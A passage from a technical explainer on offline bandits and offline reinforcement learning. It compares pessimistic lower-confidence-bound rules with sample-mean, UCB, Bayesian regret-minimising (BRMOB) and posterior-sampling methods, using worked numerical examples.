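The first line holds because the best arm's mean is inside its interval. The second holds because the rule chooses c, the arm with the highest lower bound, and the last because arm c's mean is inside its own interval. The loss is therefore at most 2b⋆, twice the best arm's allowance, even if the other arms have hardly any records. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) makes the general point that when a learner maximises a lower bound, the guarantee depends only on how far that bound underestimates the best policy.

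The same steps give weaker results for the other rules. If c has the highest average, then

μ⋆ ≤ μ̂⋆ + b⋆ ≤ μ̂_c + b⋆ ≤ μ_c + b_c + b⋆,

and if c has the highest upper bound, then

μ⋆ ≤ μ̂⋆ + b⋆ ≤ μ̂_c + b_c ≤ μ_c + 2b_c.

Both bounds contain b_c, the chosen arm's allowance, and both rules can pick an arm because that allowance is large. The regret proof for GP-UCB uses the UCB inequality. Online, choosing an uncertain arm reduces its allowance, so such losses can't continue for long, but offline the allowance stays the same because the data are fixed.

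To put numbers on this, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use the allowance

bᵢ = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2Nᵢ))

for rewards between 0 and 1, where K is the number of arms and Nᵢ is the number of records of arm i. All K intervals then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. For two arms and δ = 0.1, the allowance is 0.136 for arm A and 1.358 for arm B.

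| Rule | Index of A | Index of B | Choice | Bound on the loss | Its value if A is best and the rule chooses as shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCB | 0.764 | −0.358 | A | 2b⋆ | 0.27 |
| Sample mean | 0.900 | 1.000 | B | b⋆ + b_c | 1.49 |
| UCB | 1.036 | 2.358 | B | 2b_c | 2.72 |

If the true success rates are 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, both intervals contain the true rates, yet the sample-mean rule and UCB pick B and lose 0.7, more than 0.27. If B is the best arm instead, LCB's general bound is 2.72, which is useless because no loss can exceed 1. But A's success rate is at least 0.764 according to its interval, so choosing A can't lose more than 0.236.

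### How well the records cover the best arm

The size of b⋆ depends on how often the logging policy chose the best arm. Rashidinejad and colleagues assume that the records are independent and that each comes from the best arm with probability at least 1/C⋆, where C⋆ is the coverage constant. C⋆ can be as low as 1 if the logging policy always chose the best arm, and must be at least 10 if it did so a tenth of the time. They place no condition on the other arms.

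The sample-mean rule can fail even when the data cover the best arm well. In one of their examples with 500 records, the best arm always gives 0.6 and supplies about 91% of the records. The rest come from 125 million other arms, each of which gives 0.63 half the time and nothing otherwise. About 45 of these arms appear in the data, nearly always once each, and at least one of them almost certainly shows a reward of 0.63. The sample-mean rule picks such an arm and loses 0.285 in expected reward. LCB picks the best arm because, with δ = 1/500, that arm's allowance is about 0.17, compared with 3.6 for an arm with one record.

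That example needs more arms as the dataset grows. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) gives one with a fixed set of arms. The best arm always gives a reward of 0.99 and supplies half of the records. The other arms give 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and they supply a quarter of the records, an eighth, a sixteenth and so on. Unless the dataset is enormous, some arm has only one or two records, which may all be 1s. With 20 arms, the sample-mean rule picks a wrong arm about two-thirds of the time from a thousand records and nearly half the time from a million. Its expected loss falls only from 0.33 to 0.24.

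For LCB, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that

loss ≤ 2 · √(C⋆ · ln(2K/δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, provided that N is at least 8C⋆ · ln(1/δ). The proof adds one step to the three lines above. The best arm's expected number of records is at least N/C⋆, and with high probability it has at least half its expected number. In the 20-arm example with a million records and δ = 1/N, the bound is 0.012. For ten arms, 10,000 records and δ = 0.01, it is 0.08 if half of the records are of the best arm and 0.17 if a tenth are. If only one in a thousand is, the bound guarantees nothing.

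Poor coverage of the best arm matters less if another good arm has many records. The three-line proof also works with any arm j in place of the best arm, so the chosen arm's mean is at most 2bⱼ below j's. Suppose the best of ten arms has a mean of 0.9 and ten records, while another has a mean of 0.88 and 10,000 records. At δ = 0.1, twice the allowance is 1.03 for the best arm and 0.033 for the other, so the total loss is at most 0.02 + 0.033 = 0.053.

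No rule can improve much on this rate when C⋆ is 2 or more. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider two problems in which the first arm succeeds half the time. The second arm succeeds slightly more often than that in one problem and slightly less often in the other. If a tenth of 10,000 records come from the second arm, that arm's average has a standard deviation of about 0.016. A gap of that size is hard to detect, so any rule must sometimes choose wrongly in at least one of the problems. In general, the worst-case loss is at least of order √(C⋆/N), which LCB matches up to a logarithmic factor.

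When the logging policy chose the best arm more than half the time, a rule that ignores the rewards and picks the arm with the most records can do better than LCB. If the policy chose the best arm with probability 80%, the chance that this arm has half or fewer of 100 records is below one in a billion. LCB's guaranteed rate is still only of order 1/√N in this case. But the simpler rule fails completely if the logging policy usually chose a worse arm. LCB turns into this rule when its allowance is very large, and into the sample-mean rule when the allowance is very small. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no single setting of the allowance gives the best rate in both situations.

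If the learner must choose an arm in each of several situations, such as for each type of patient, LCB reaches the best rate for every C⋆, up to logarithmic factors. Picking the most frequent arm can fail in this setting even when most records show good decisions, because the records for a rare type of patient may mostly show bad ones.

More recent work still starts from pessimism. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces offline learning through LCB for bandits before moving to harder problems. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes a variant in which the learner is also penalized for departing from a reference policy. With pessimism, the loss in this setting can shrink as 1/N instead of 1/√N.

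### Decisions with many steps

Jin and colleagues mainly studied offline reinforcement learning, in which each action also affects the situation the learner faces next. Their method, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step, like the exact Bayesian solution described earlier. At each step it estimates the total future reward of each action, subtracts an allowance for uncertainty and picks the action with the highest result. If the allowances are large enough to cover the estimation errors, the loss is at most twice the expected sum of the allowances under the best policy, so actions that policy never takes don't enter the bound.

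When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the estimate is also the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior, and the allowance is β posterior standard deviations. For unrelated Gaussian arms with prior and reward variances of 1, the index becomes

posterior mean − β · posterior standard deviation,

which is the Gaussian Bayes-UCB index with a minus sign in place of the plus. With β = 1.645 it would be the 5% posterior quantile. The proof uses a much larger β, which grows with the number of features and steps, since the allowances must hold for all situations and actions at once. Jin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this guarantee in the worst case by more than a constant times β.

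They assume little about the data. The logging policy may have adapted its choices to earlier rewards, as Thompson sampling does, provided that each reward and next situation came from the true process. Rashidinejad and colleagues' guarantee, by contrast, requires independent records.

Pessimism matters more in longer problems because there are more policies to choose from. Four possible actions in each of ten situations already give more than a million policies. In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) show that underestimating most policies is harmless if the estimate for one good policy is accurate, but a single large overestimate can ruin the choice. A learner that doesn't adjust its estimates for uncertainty therefore needs data about every policy. Buckman and colleagues also argue that real problems are usually close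 to this worst case, because bad policies greatly outnumber good ones and most policies have little data, though this is a judgement rather than part of their theorem.

They also allow partial pessimism, in which the learner subtracts only a fraction α of each allowance. For a bandit, the loss is then at most

(1 + α) · b⋆ + (1 − α) · (the largest allowance of any arm).

At α = 0 this bound is the sample-mean rule's worst-case guarantee, and at α = 1 it is LCB's 2b⋆. If arm A is better than arm B, the bound falls from 1.49 at α = 0 to 0.88 at α = ½ and 0.27 at α = 1. When all arms have the same allowance, the bound does not depend on α.

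Another form of pessimism penalises policies for differing from the logging policy, without measuring uncertainty directly. This is easier to compute, but the penalty doesn't shrink as evidence accumulates, so the learner may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited data.

Uncertainty is hard to measure with neural networks because there is no simple count of records for each situation and action. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attribute earlier failures of uncertainty penalties to poor uncertainty estimates. They train several networks and use the spread of the networks' predictions as the penalty. This spread is unreliable early in training, so their method keeps the policy close to the recorded actions at first and gradually relaxes this constraint. They report that it matched or beat the best existing methods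 on a standard set of offline tasks, with about a third of the previous leader's training time.

### A single choice between arms A and B

Ranking arms A and B by posterior lower quantiles or posterior means gives the same order as LCB. The 5% quantile is 0.838 for A and 0.224 for B, and the posterior means are 0.892 and 0.667. Sample means and the upper quantiles that Bayes-UCB uses favour B instead. The three-line proof also works for posterior intervals, but the probability that they contain the true means then depends on the prior.

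Smith and Winkler proposed using posterior means to correct the optimiser's curse. If the prior is right, the chosen arm's true mean equals its posterior mean on average, whatever selection rule is used, because the choice depends only on data the posterior already includes. In this case, the correction is enough to put A ahead of B.

Thompson sampling chooses B with the probability of 20.3% found earlier. The expected reward of a single choice is therefore

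0.797 × 0.892 + 0.203 × 0.667 = 0.846,

compared with 0.892 for always choosing A. If the choice applies to a million future users, the difference is about 46,000 successes on average. It doesn't matter whether the learner draws once and gives everyone the same arm or draws again for each user without updating the posterior. The average is 0.846 either way, but a single draw carries a 20% risk that every user gets B.

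As in the exact Bayesian solution, no random rule can have a higher expected reward than the best single choice, however many arms there are. The expected reward of a random choice is an average of the arms' posterior means, weighted by the choice probabilities, so it can't exceed the highest mean. Offline, every choice is like the last round of that earlier problem. But a learner that wants to limit its worst-case regret, rather than maximize expected reward, may still have a reason to randomize.

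### Why posterior draws conflict with pessimism

In the online problem, trying B gives up some expected reward now for information that can improve later choices. Knowing for certain which arm is better would raise the expected reward from 0.892 to 0.904, a gain of 0.012 in every remaining round. Each trial of B lowers the expected reward by 0.225, so the possible gain over a thousand rounds would offset the loss from about fifty trials. In the offline problem, choosing B loses just as much reward, but nobody observes the result in time to use it.

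Uncertainty also affects the two rules in opposite ways. Suppose one arm's mean is known to be 1 and another arm's mean has a normal posterior centered at 0. The table shows what happens as that posterior widens.

| Standard deviation of the uncertain arm | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Thompson sampling picks it | 2.3% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Its 5% quantile | −0.82 | −1.64 | −3.29 |

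The expected loss from choosing the uncertain arm is 1 in every column. But as uncertainty about that arm grows, Thompson sampling chooses it more often, whereas a lower-quantile rule ranks it lower. If the uncertain arm had the higher posterior mean, more uncertainty would make Thompson sampling choose it less often, but never less than half the time. A lower-quantile rule could reject it altogether.

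The LCB proof also fails if random draws replace the lower bounds, because its last line requires the chosen arm's index to be no higher than that arm's true mean. A posterior draw is too high about half the time, and picking the largest draw favours those overestimates. When B wins, its draw averages 0.943, although its expected success rate is still 0.667. Random sampling thus adds a second optimiser's curse to posteriors that had already corrected for the one in the data. Later offline methods based on posterior samples have to deal with this, for example by taking the lowest of several draws.

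### When pessimism gives up expected reward

In the examples so far, the arm with the highest posterior mean has also had the highest lower quantile, but this need not be the case. Suppose B has nine successes in nine trials instead of one in one. Its posterior is then Beta(10,1), with mean 10/11 = 0.909 and 5% quantile 0.05^(1/10) = 0.741.

| | Arm A, 90 of 100 | Arm B, 9 of 9 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
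| Sample mean | 0.900 | 1.000 | B |
| Posterior mean | 0.892 | 0.909 | B |
| 95% quantile | 0.938 | 0.995 | B |
| 5% quantile | 0.838 | 0.741 | A |
| Probability of being better | 33.6% | 66.4% | – |

B now has the higher expected reward and is twice as likely as A to be the better arm, but a learner that uses the 5% quantile still picks A, which lowers its expected reward by 0.017. If every observation of B is a success, B's posterior mean passes A's at the eighth success, but its 5% quantile doesn't pass A's until the sixteenth. Thompson sampling has an expected reward of 0.903 here, which is better than pessimism but worse than always choosing B.

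The pessimistic learner accepts the lower average to reduce the risk of a bad outcome. A's success rate has a 5% probability of being below 0.838, while B's has a 17% probability. As with the rare large losses in the previous section, this protection matters more for one big decision than for thousands of small ones.

The choice of B also depends heavily on the prior. With a Beta(2,2) prior, which favours middling success rates slightly more than the uniform prior does, the posterior means are 0.885 for A and 0.846 for B, which puts A ahead. The change lowers A's estimate by less than 0.01 and B's by more than 0.06, because A's rests on a hundred trials and B's on only nine.

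## From 2021: the case against pessimism, and randomising as a hedge

LCB's guarantee limits the loss to twice the best arm's allowance, so it is strong only when the records include many trials of that arm. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked how pessimism compares with other rules if we assume nothing about which arms the logging policy favoured.

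### Three rules with the same worst case

Xiao and colleagues fix the number of records Nᵢ of each arm and allow any means between 0 and 1, with noise no more spread out than a normal distribution with variance 1. The rules they compare pick the arm with the largest

μ̂ᵢ + α/√Nᵢ.

A negative α gives LCB, a positive α gives UCB, and α = 0 gives the sample-mean rule. For K arms, the standard allowance at confidence level 1 − δ is β/√Nᵢ, with β = √(2 · ln(K/δ)). They proved that, for a suitable δ, every α from −β to β keeps the expected loss in every problem below

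12 · √(ln(K/δ) / N_min),

where N_min is the number of records of the least-sampled arm. They also proved that any rule loses at least a constant times 1/√N_min in some problem. In the worst case, LCB, UCB and the sample-mean rule are therefore all as good as a rule can be, up to a logarithmic factor.

The errors come from the least-sampled arm, which LCB tends to pass over when it is the best and UCB tends to pick when it is bad. Rashidinejad and colleagues judged LCB more favourably because their coverage constant C⋆ excludes problems in which the best arm is rare in the data.

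The rules can differ greatly on a particular problem. Suppose one arm has 400 records and another has 100, the noise has variance 1, and the means differ by 0.3. With α = −2 for LCB and 2 for UCB, the allowances are 0.1 and 0.2. The table gives each rule's chance of picking the worse arm.

| | Arm with 400 records is better | Arm with 100 records is better |
|---|---|---|
| LCB | 0.02% | 3.7% |
| Sample mean | 0.36% | 0.36% |
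| UCB | 3.7% | 0.02% |

LCB's error rate is about 200 times higher in one case than in the other, and UCB has the same two rates with the cases swapped. With four times as many records of each arm, all these errors become very rare, but the ratio between the two rates grows to about 20,000.

Xiao and colleagues generalised this. Their benchmark for each problem was the lowest loss that any minimax-optimal rule achieves on it. They proved that for every rule there is some problem on which its loss exceeds the benchmark by a factor that grows exponentially in √N_min, so no offline rule can be close to the benchmark on every problem. A single online rule can match the Lai-Robbins bound for every set of means, because the learner can go back to a neglected arm. An offline learner can make one kind of mistake rarer only by making the opposite kind more common.

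### Which logging policies favour which rule

LCB does well if at least one good arm has many records. UCB does well if there is a good arm such that every worse arm has many records, because UCB can then rule those arms out. Xiao and colleagues' bound for the sample-mean rule is small only if both conditions hold for the same good arm, and in that case LCB and UCB also do well.

To check these predictions, they simulated 100 arms whose means fell from 1 in steps of 0.01, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. They ran each rule 500 times on data from each of four logging policies.

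| Logging policy | Rule with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Best arm supplies 30% of the records; the others share the rest equally | LCB |
| 10th-best arm supplies 30%; the others share the rest equally | LCB |
| Best arm is very rare; the others share the rest equally | UCB |
| Ten best arms are very rare; the others share the rest equally | UCB |

In a dataset of 10,000 records, the first policy gives 3,000 records of the best arm and about 71 of each other arm. The third gives one record of the best arm and about 101 of each of the others. With the third policy's data, UCB picks the best arm because that is the only arm the data have not shown to be worse.

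The conditions that favour UCB are stricter, since the logging policy must have tried the bad arms and avoided the good ones. Suppose that m of K arms, picked at random, have unlimited records and the rest have one each. Xiao and colleagues proved that their bound for LCB is then lower than their bound for UCB with probability at least 1 − 1/C(K, m), where C(K, m) is the number of ways to choose m arms from K. For ten arms, five of them well sampled, this probability is at least 251/252. Because a lower bound does not guarantee a lower loss, they also simulated up to 10,000 random problems for each number of arms. With two arms, LCB and UCB each did better on half of the problems. As the number of arms grew, the share of problems on which LCB was best quickly approached 100%.

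Real logs are seldom random in this sense. If doctors tend to prescribe treatments that work, LCB's advantage is even larger. If a company's records cover only its old, mediocre products, its situation is closer to the cases that favour UCB, though using UCB would commit the company to a product it has hardly tested.

### A criterion that singles out LCB

Xiao and colleagues found one criterion that does favour pessimism. They divide each rule's loss on a problem by the difficulty of predicting the best arm's value, defined as the error a good estimator would make if the best arm were known. This error is proportional to 1/√N⋆, where N⋆ is the number of records of the best arm. The ratio for LCB is at most a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of records, while the other two rules have no such bound.

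A two-armed example shows why. The best arm's mean is 0.1 higher than the other's, and the other arm has only one record. Even as the number of records on the best arm grows without limit, UCB's expected loss stays at or above 0.05 and the sample-mean rule's stays at or above 0.046.

Under this criterion, the loss must be small when the best arm has many records but may be large when it has few. The criterion therefore suits someone who mainly wants to avoid doing worse than a well-documented option. Someone who would be just as sorry to miss an effective but rarely tried treatment has no reason to accept it. Xiao and colleagues describe the result as a characterisation of pessimism. They also mention an older justification from economics. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, including an aversion to uncertainty, must rank choices by their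 worst-case expected utility.

### The regret of playing safe

Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2024), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, object to pessimism from a Bayesian position. They keep the dataset fixed and treat the means as uncertain, with the posterior describing that uncertainty. A policy π gives arm a the probability πₐ, and its value is the average Σₐ πₐ · μₐ. Their high-confidence Bayesian regret is the smallest ε for which

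P( maxₐ μₐ − Σₐ πₐ · μₐ ≤ ε | data ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.1, it is the 90% quantile of the policy's regret under the posterior.

A low-risk arm can score badly on this measure. Suppose arm S always gives a reward of 0, and arm U's mean has a normal posterior with mean 1.6 and standard deviation 1. The 5% quantile for U is −0.04, so a rule that ranks arms by this quantile picks S. But U is better with probability 94.5%. Choosing S has an expected regret of 1.62 and a 90% regret quantile of 2.88, compared with 0.02 and 0 for choosing U. LCB penalises U because its mean might be low, whereas regret also counts the reward that the learner misses if U's mean is high.

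In Petrik and colleagues' own example, one arm has a known mean of 0, and several others have posterior mean b · σ and standard deviation σ, where b is the number of standard deviations that LCB subtracts. Every index is then 0, so LCB can pick the known arm. They mainly criticise FlatOPO, an LCB rule that Hong, Kveton and colleagues published in 2023. It subtracts √(5d · ln(1/δ)) standard deviations, where d is the number of features. For ten unrelated arms and δ = 0.1, this is 10.7. With σ = 1, FlatOPO can therefore pick the known arm over one whose posterior mean is 10.7, although the chance that the other arm is worse is below one in 10²⁶. The 90% regret quantile is 13.0 for the known arm and at most 4.3 for each of the others.

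This example shows that every large penalty fails on some posterior, because the means are chosen to match the penalty. It does not show that penalties always increase regret. Suppose that nine uncertain arms have independent posteriors with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1, and the safe arm still pays 0. The 90% regret quantile is then 2.47 for the safe arm and 2.93 for an uncertain one. The uncertain arm's quantile is higher because that arm may itself turn out badly, in addition to the risk that one of the other eight turns out very well. Here mild pessimism lowers the 90% regret quantile but also lowers expected reward by 0.2. Petrik and colleagues' theorem is consistent with such cases, since it rules out only penalties above a threshold.

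### Splitting the choice as a hedge

Mixing arms can reduce the risk of high regret without lowering expected reward. For example, if the means of two arms, μ₁ and μ₂, have independent normal posteriors, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then the difference D = μ₂ − μ₁ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √2.

If everyone gets arm 1, the regret is D when D is positive and 0 otherwise. Its 90% quantile is 1.28 × √2 = 1.81. If half of the users get each arm, the policy earns the average of the two means, and the regret is |D|/2. Its 90% quantile is ½ × 1.645 × √2 = 1.16. The expected regret is 0.56 for both policies. Splitting the users gives up the 50% chance of zero regret but makes large regret less likely, because half of the users get the better arm whichever it is.

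The gain exists only if the policy's reward is averaged over many uses. Suppose instead that a hospital tosses one coin and then gives every patient the same treatment. The regret is 0 if the coin picks the better arm and |D| if it picks the worse one, so for any ε of 0 or more,

P(regret > ε) = ½ · P(|D| > ε) = P(D > ε).

This is the same distribution as for the fixed choice, so the 90% quantile is again 1.81. A website that draws separately for each of a million visitors gets the lower figure. Petrik and colleagues' definition includes this averaging, because it scores a policy by its average reward and not by the reward of the arm drawn.

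Hedging also helps without a prior, as a diagram in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* illustrates. Suppose one arm's mean lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another's between 0 and 1. LCB picks the first arm. Choosing either arm can lose as much as 0.6 compared with the better arm, whereas splitting evenly between them can lose at most 0.3.

Thompson sampling randomises to gather information that improves later choices, whereas a hedge works even if nobody records another result. The best proportions usually differ too, as the next table shows for two arms with independent normal posteriors, means of 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 1.

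| Share of uses given to the arm with mean 1 | 90% regret quantile | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (posterior-mean rule) | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| 87% (lowest regret quantile) | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 76% (Thompson sampling) | 0.86 | 0.44 |

A small hedge lowers the quantile, but Thompson sampling's larger hedge raises it above its value with no hedge. Because the posterior means differ, each use of the second arm now also lowers expected reward.

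### BRMOB

Petrik and colleagues' algorithm, BRMOB (Bayesian Regret Minimization for Offline Bandits), searches for a good hedge when there are many arms. With a Gaussian posterior, the policy's regret relative to any single arm a is also Gaussian, with some mean mₐ(π) and standard deviation sₐ(π). The regret relative to the best arm is the largest of these and has no simple formula, so BRMOB uses an upper bound on its quantile. Dividing the error probability δ equally among K arms gives

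regret quantile ≤ maxₐ [ mₐ(π) + z · sₐ(π) ],

where z is the standard normal quantile of order 1 − δ/K. Another bound depends on the number of features instead of the number of arms and is better when there are few features. BRMOB finds the policy that minimises the smaller bound with a standard convex-optimisation solver. It can then tighten the bound by dividing δ unequally among the arms, and repeat the search.

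For two arms with equal posterior means, BRMOB returns the even split, and its bound of 1.16 is exact. When the means are 1 and 0, its basic version uses the arm with the higher mean only 71% of the time. The regret quantile is then 0.95, worse than the 0.81 from always using that arm. One round of tightening raises the share to 83% and lowers the quantile to 0.74. The basic version can hedge too much because it minimises a bound that treats all arms alike.

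Even so, the basic version did well in the published experiments. These used synthetic problems with normal priors and δ = 0.1, and the results were averaged over 100 runs. Some problems had 5 or 50 unrelated arms, and others had four features and 10, 50 or 100 arms. Petrik and colleagues compared BRMOB with FlatOPO, the posterior-mean rule and a method that used 4,000 posterior samples to find the single arm with the lowest regret quantile. BRMOB had clearly lower regret than the others, especially with little data. Its advantage was least secure when the arms far outnumbered the features.

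The posterior-mean rule also did much better than FlatOPO. We would learn little about pessimism in general from this result alone, because FlatOPO's penalty is extreme, at 24 standard deviations for 50 features. But Petrik and colleagues also tried other penalties, and FlatOPO did not beat the posterior-mean rule with any of them. The posterior was correct in all these problems, so the experiments did not test what happens when the prior is wrong.

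### The best rule depends on the objective

Petrik and colleagues concede that LCB is right for a different goal. If the learner must choose one arm and wants the highest possible 10% quantile of reward, then with Gaussian posteriors it should maximise

posterior mean − 1.28 · posterior standard deviation,

which is LCB with a moderate penalty. If mixtures are allowed, a hedge can do better here too. For two independent arms with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the 10% quantile of reward is −1.28 for either arm and −0.91 for an even split, again provided that the rewards are averaged.

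The posterior-mean rule, which maximises expected reward, also minimises expected regret, because the best arm's expected value is the same whatever the learner does. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) shows that this rule has a guarantee much like LCB's. Let m(a) be arm a's posterior mean, c the arm with the highest one, and J⋆ the unknown best arm. Since m(c) is at least m(J⋆),

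E[μ(J⋆) − μ(c) | data] = E[μ(J⋆) − m(c) | data] ≤ E[μ(J⋆) − m(J⋆) | data].

The expected loss from choosing the arm with the highest posterior mean is at most the average amount by which the posterior mean underestimates the best arm, so uncertainty about the other arms does not enter the bound directly. LCB needs a penalty to get this kind of bound because the arm with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated, which is known as the optimiser's curse. Posterior means already correct for this if the prior is right.

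The same work says it disagrees with Hong and colleagues, who use pessimism, because its measure averages over datasets as well as means, while theirs fixes the dataset. But acting on the posterior mean also minimises expected regret for each fixed dataset, so the case for another rule has to rest on a concern with bad outcomes or on doubts about the prior.

*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) tested the prediction on simulated problems drawn from the prior, and the posterior-mean rule performed better on average than a pessimistic one. The pessimistic rule's penalty was again large (the formula gives 5.2 posterior standard deviations for ten features and δ = 0.05), so the simulation provides little evidence about mild penalties.

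Other goals are possible. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) also measures regret against the logging policy's average reward, which matters to an organisation that mainly wants to avoid doing worse than before.

### The defence of pessimism

The Bayesian results depend on the prior, whereas LCB's guarantee holds with high probability for each fixed set of means. The difference is greatest for an arm with no records, because its posterior mean is its prior mean. If the prior is too favourable to such arms, the posterior-mean rule may pick one, but a frequentist LCB rule never picks an untested arm when a tested one is available. Bayesian lower quantiles offer less protection because they also depend on the prior.

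Pessimism also suits decisions in which harm from an unproven option is worse than missing a benefit. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the example of a medical system that recommends a treatment because it looks effective in limited data, although it may be unsafe. This is an argument about values, and it applies even if the prior is correct. A learner could instead maximise an expected reward that includes the harm, but only if someone can say how bad the harm would be.

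Researchers have continued to develop the theory of pessimistic methods. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) selects policies by a new lower confidence bound, derived from the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets on the data. With tighter bounds of this kind, a pessimistic learner rejects fewer good policies merely because their value is uncertain.

The strongest recent results without explicit pessimism come from a setting in which the learner can still react to rewards after training. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) begins with an example with two arms, where all the records come from one arm that succeeds half the time. A learner with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always uses this arm. The paper's Bayesian learner briefly tries the unseen arm during a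 test of 100 rounds, then keeps whichever arm seems better. It did slightly worse than the pessimistic learner when the unseen arm was worse, and much better when that arm was better.

The gain comes from feedback during the test. If the unseen arm's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, its expected value is 0.5. A learner that must commit in advance therefore gains nothing by choosing it, while one that could find out which arm was better would average 0.625.

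Ni and colleagues extended the idea to robot control and similar tasks with NEUBAY, an algorithm that trains several models of the environment, treats them as samples from a posterior, and learns a policy that adapts to what it observes. On 33 standard datasets, it performed about as well overall as the leading pessimistic methods and beat the best previous results on seven. It did best on datasets of poor decisions and on datasets of middling decisions with moderate coverage. NEUBAY does not penalise uncertain actions, but it ends a simulated run when the models disagree too much, so it still limits how much it relies on predictions that the data do not support.

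## From 2021: posterior sampling on logged data, with and without live action afterwards

A learner that must commit to an arm using fixed data gains no expected reward by acting on a random posterior draw. But it can still combine many draws to help it choose. If live trials follow, acting on a random draw regains some of its value, because later choices can use the results.

### Training one policy on many draws

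Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, studied problems with many steps, in which the learner doesn't know how its actions change the situation. Their worst-case method keeps every model of the environment that fits the records about as well as the best-fitting one, then searches for the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. Like LCB, it needs good coverage only of the policy it tries to match. But the search takes too much computation in large problems, so they also proposed PS-PO, which uses posterior draws instead of the worst case.

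PS-PO starts with a policy that gives every action the same probability and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a complete model of the environment from the posterior.
2. Compute each action's advantage under that model, which is how much more reward it brings than the current policy does on average.
3. Multiply each action's probability by exp(η · advantage), where η is a small step size, and rescale.

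No new data arrive, so the posterior never changes, but each round uses a fresh draw from it. The drawn models agree where the records are plentiful and disagree elsewhere. An action that looks good in one draw because of an error will probably look worse in the next. If the learner used a single model throughout, it would exploit that model's errors in every update.

In a bandit, after T rounds, the policy chooses each arm with probability proportional to exp(η · the sum of the arm's T draws), and that sum is close to T times the arm's posterior mean. In the earlier table, arm A had 90 successes in 100 trials and arm B had one success in one trial. With η = 0.1, the policy chooses A about 90% of the time after 100 rounds, and B only about once in 80,000 times after 500 rounds. If the learner reused its first draw in every round, it would end up with B 20.3% of the time.

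With enough fresh draws, PS-PO therefore becomes the posterior-mean rule in a bandit. It needs no penalty for uncertainty, but it isn't cautious. If B had nine successes in nine trials, PS-PO would choose B, whereas a rule based on the 5% quantile would choose A.

### Why even one draw has a guarantee

Uehara and Sun's proof begins with a simpler rule that acts on a single draw. It uses the same device as Russo and Van Roy's proof for the online problem, with a lower bound L in place of the upper bound U. For a bandit, the chosen arm J and the best arm J⋆ have the same distribution given the data, so

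E[μ(J⋆) − μ(J)] = E[μ(J⋆) − L(J⋆)] + E[L(J) − μ(J)].

L rarely exceeds an arm's true mean, so the second term is at most slightly above zero. The first term depends only on how far L falls below the best arm's mean. Acting on one draw therefore has a guarantee like LCB's, but only on average over the prior.

A single draw can still be a poor way to choose. With the 5% quantiles of A and B as L, the first term is 0.904 − 0.713 = 0.191 and the second is 0.713 − 0.846 = −0.133. The guarantee is a loss of at most 0.191, and the actual expected loss is the sum of the two terms, 0.058. Always choosing A would lose only 0.012.

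For PS-PO with a finite set M of candidate models and n records, Uehara and Sun proved that the expected loss is at most a constant times

√(C · ln(|M| · n) / n) + √(ln K / T),

where K is the number of actions, C is the coverage constant averaged over the prior, and the constant depends on how far ahead the problem looks. The second term shrinks with more rounds of computation and needs no more data.

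The theorem's guarantee applies to the best of the T policies PS-PO produces, but the algorithm returns the last one. Without live trials, nobody can tell which policy is best. However, the proof adds up the losses of all T policies, so a policy picked from them at random should have the same guarantee on average.

### A prior that favours low values

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *On Sample-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a guarantee for each fixed environment. Their method also alternates between posterior draws and small policy updates, but it draws estimates of each action's total future reward instead of complete models. Before each draw, it multiplies the prior density by

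exp(−λ · the current policy's value),

so draws in which the current policy does badly become more likely. After T rounds, the learner returns one of the T policies at random.

A Gaussian bandit shows what this pessimistic prior does. Suppose arm i has posterior mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ, and the current policy chooses it with probability πᵢ. The extra factor leaves the variance unchanged and lowers the mean to

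mᵢ − λ · πᵢ · vᵢ.

The penalty is large only for an arm that is uncertain and that the policy often uses. For independent arms, the updates move the policy towards the one that maximises

Σᵢ πᵢ · mᵢ − (λ/2) · Σᵢ πᵢ² · vᵢ.

This is the policy's expected reward minus λ/2 times the posterior variance of its average reward. The pessimistic prior therefore leads to hedging, as in BRMOB, although the two methods measure risk differently.

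Suppose again that B has nine successes in nine trials, and approximate both posteriors by normal distributions. With λ below about 2.5, the policy always chooses B, the arm with the higher posterior mean. With λ = 10 it chooses B about a third of the time. With a very large λ it still chooses B 12% of the time, whereas LCB would never choose it.

For a problem with H steps, K recorded episodes and total rewards between −b and b, Nguyen-Tang and Arora bound the expected loss relative to any policy π by about

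H · b · √(C(π) · d / K),

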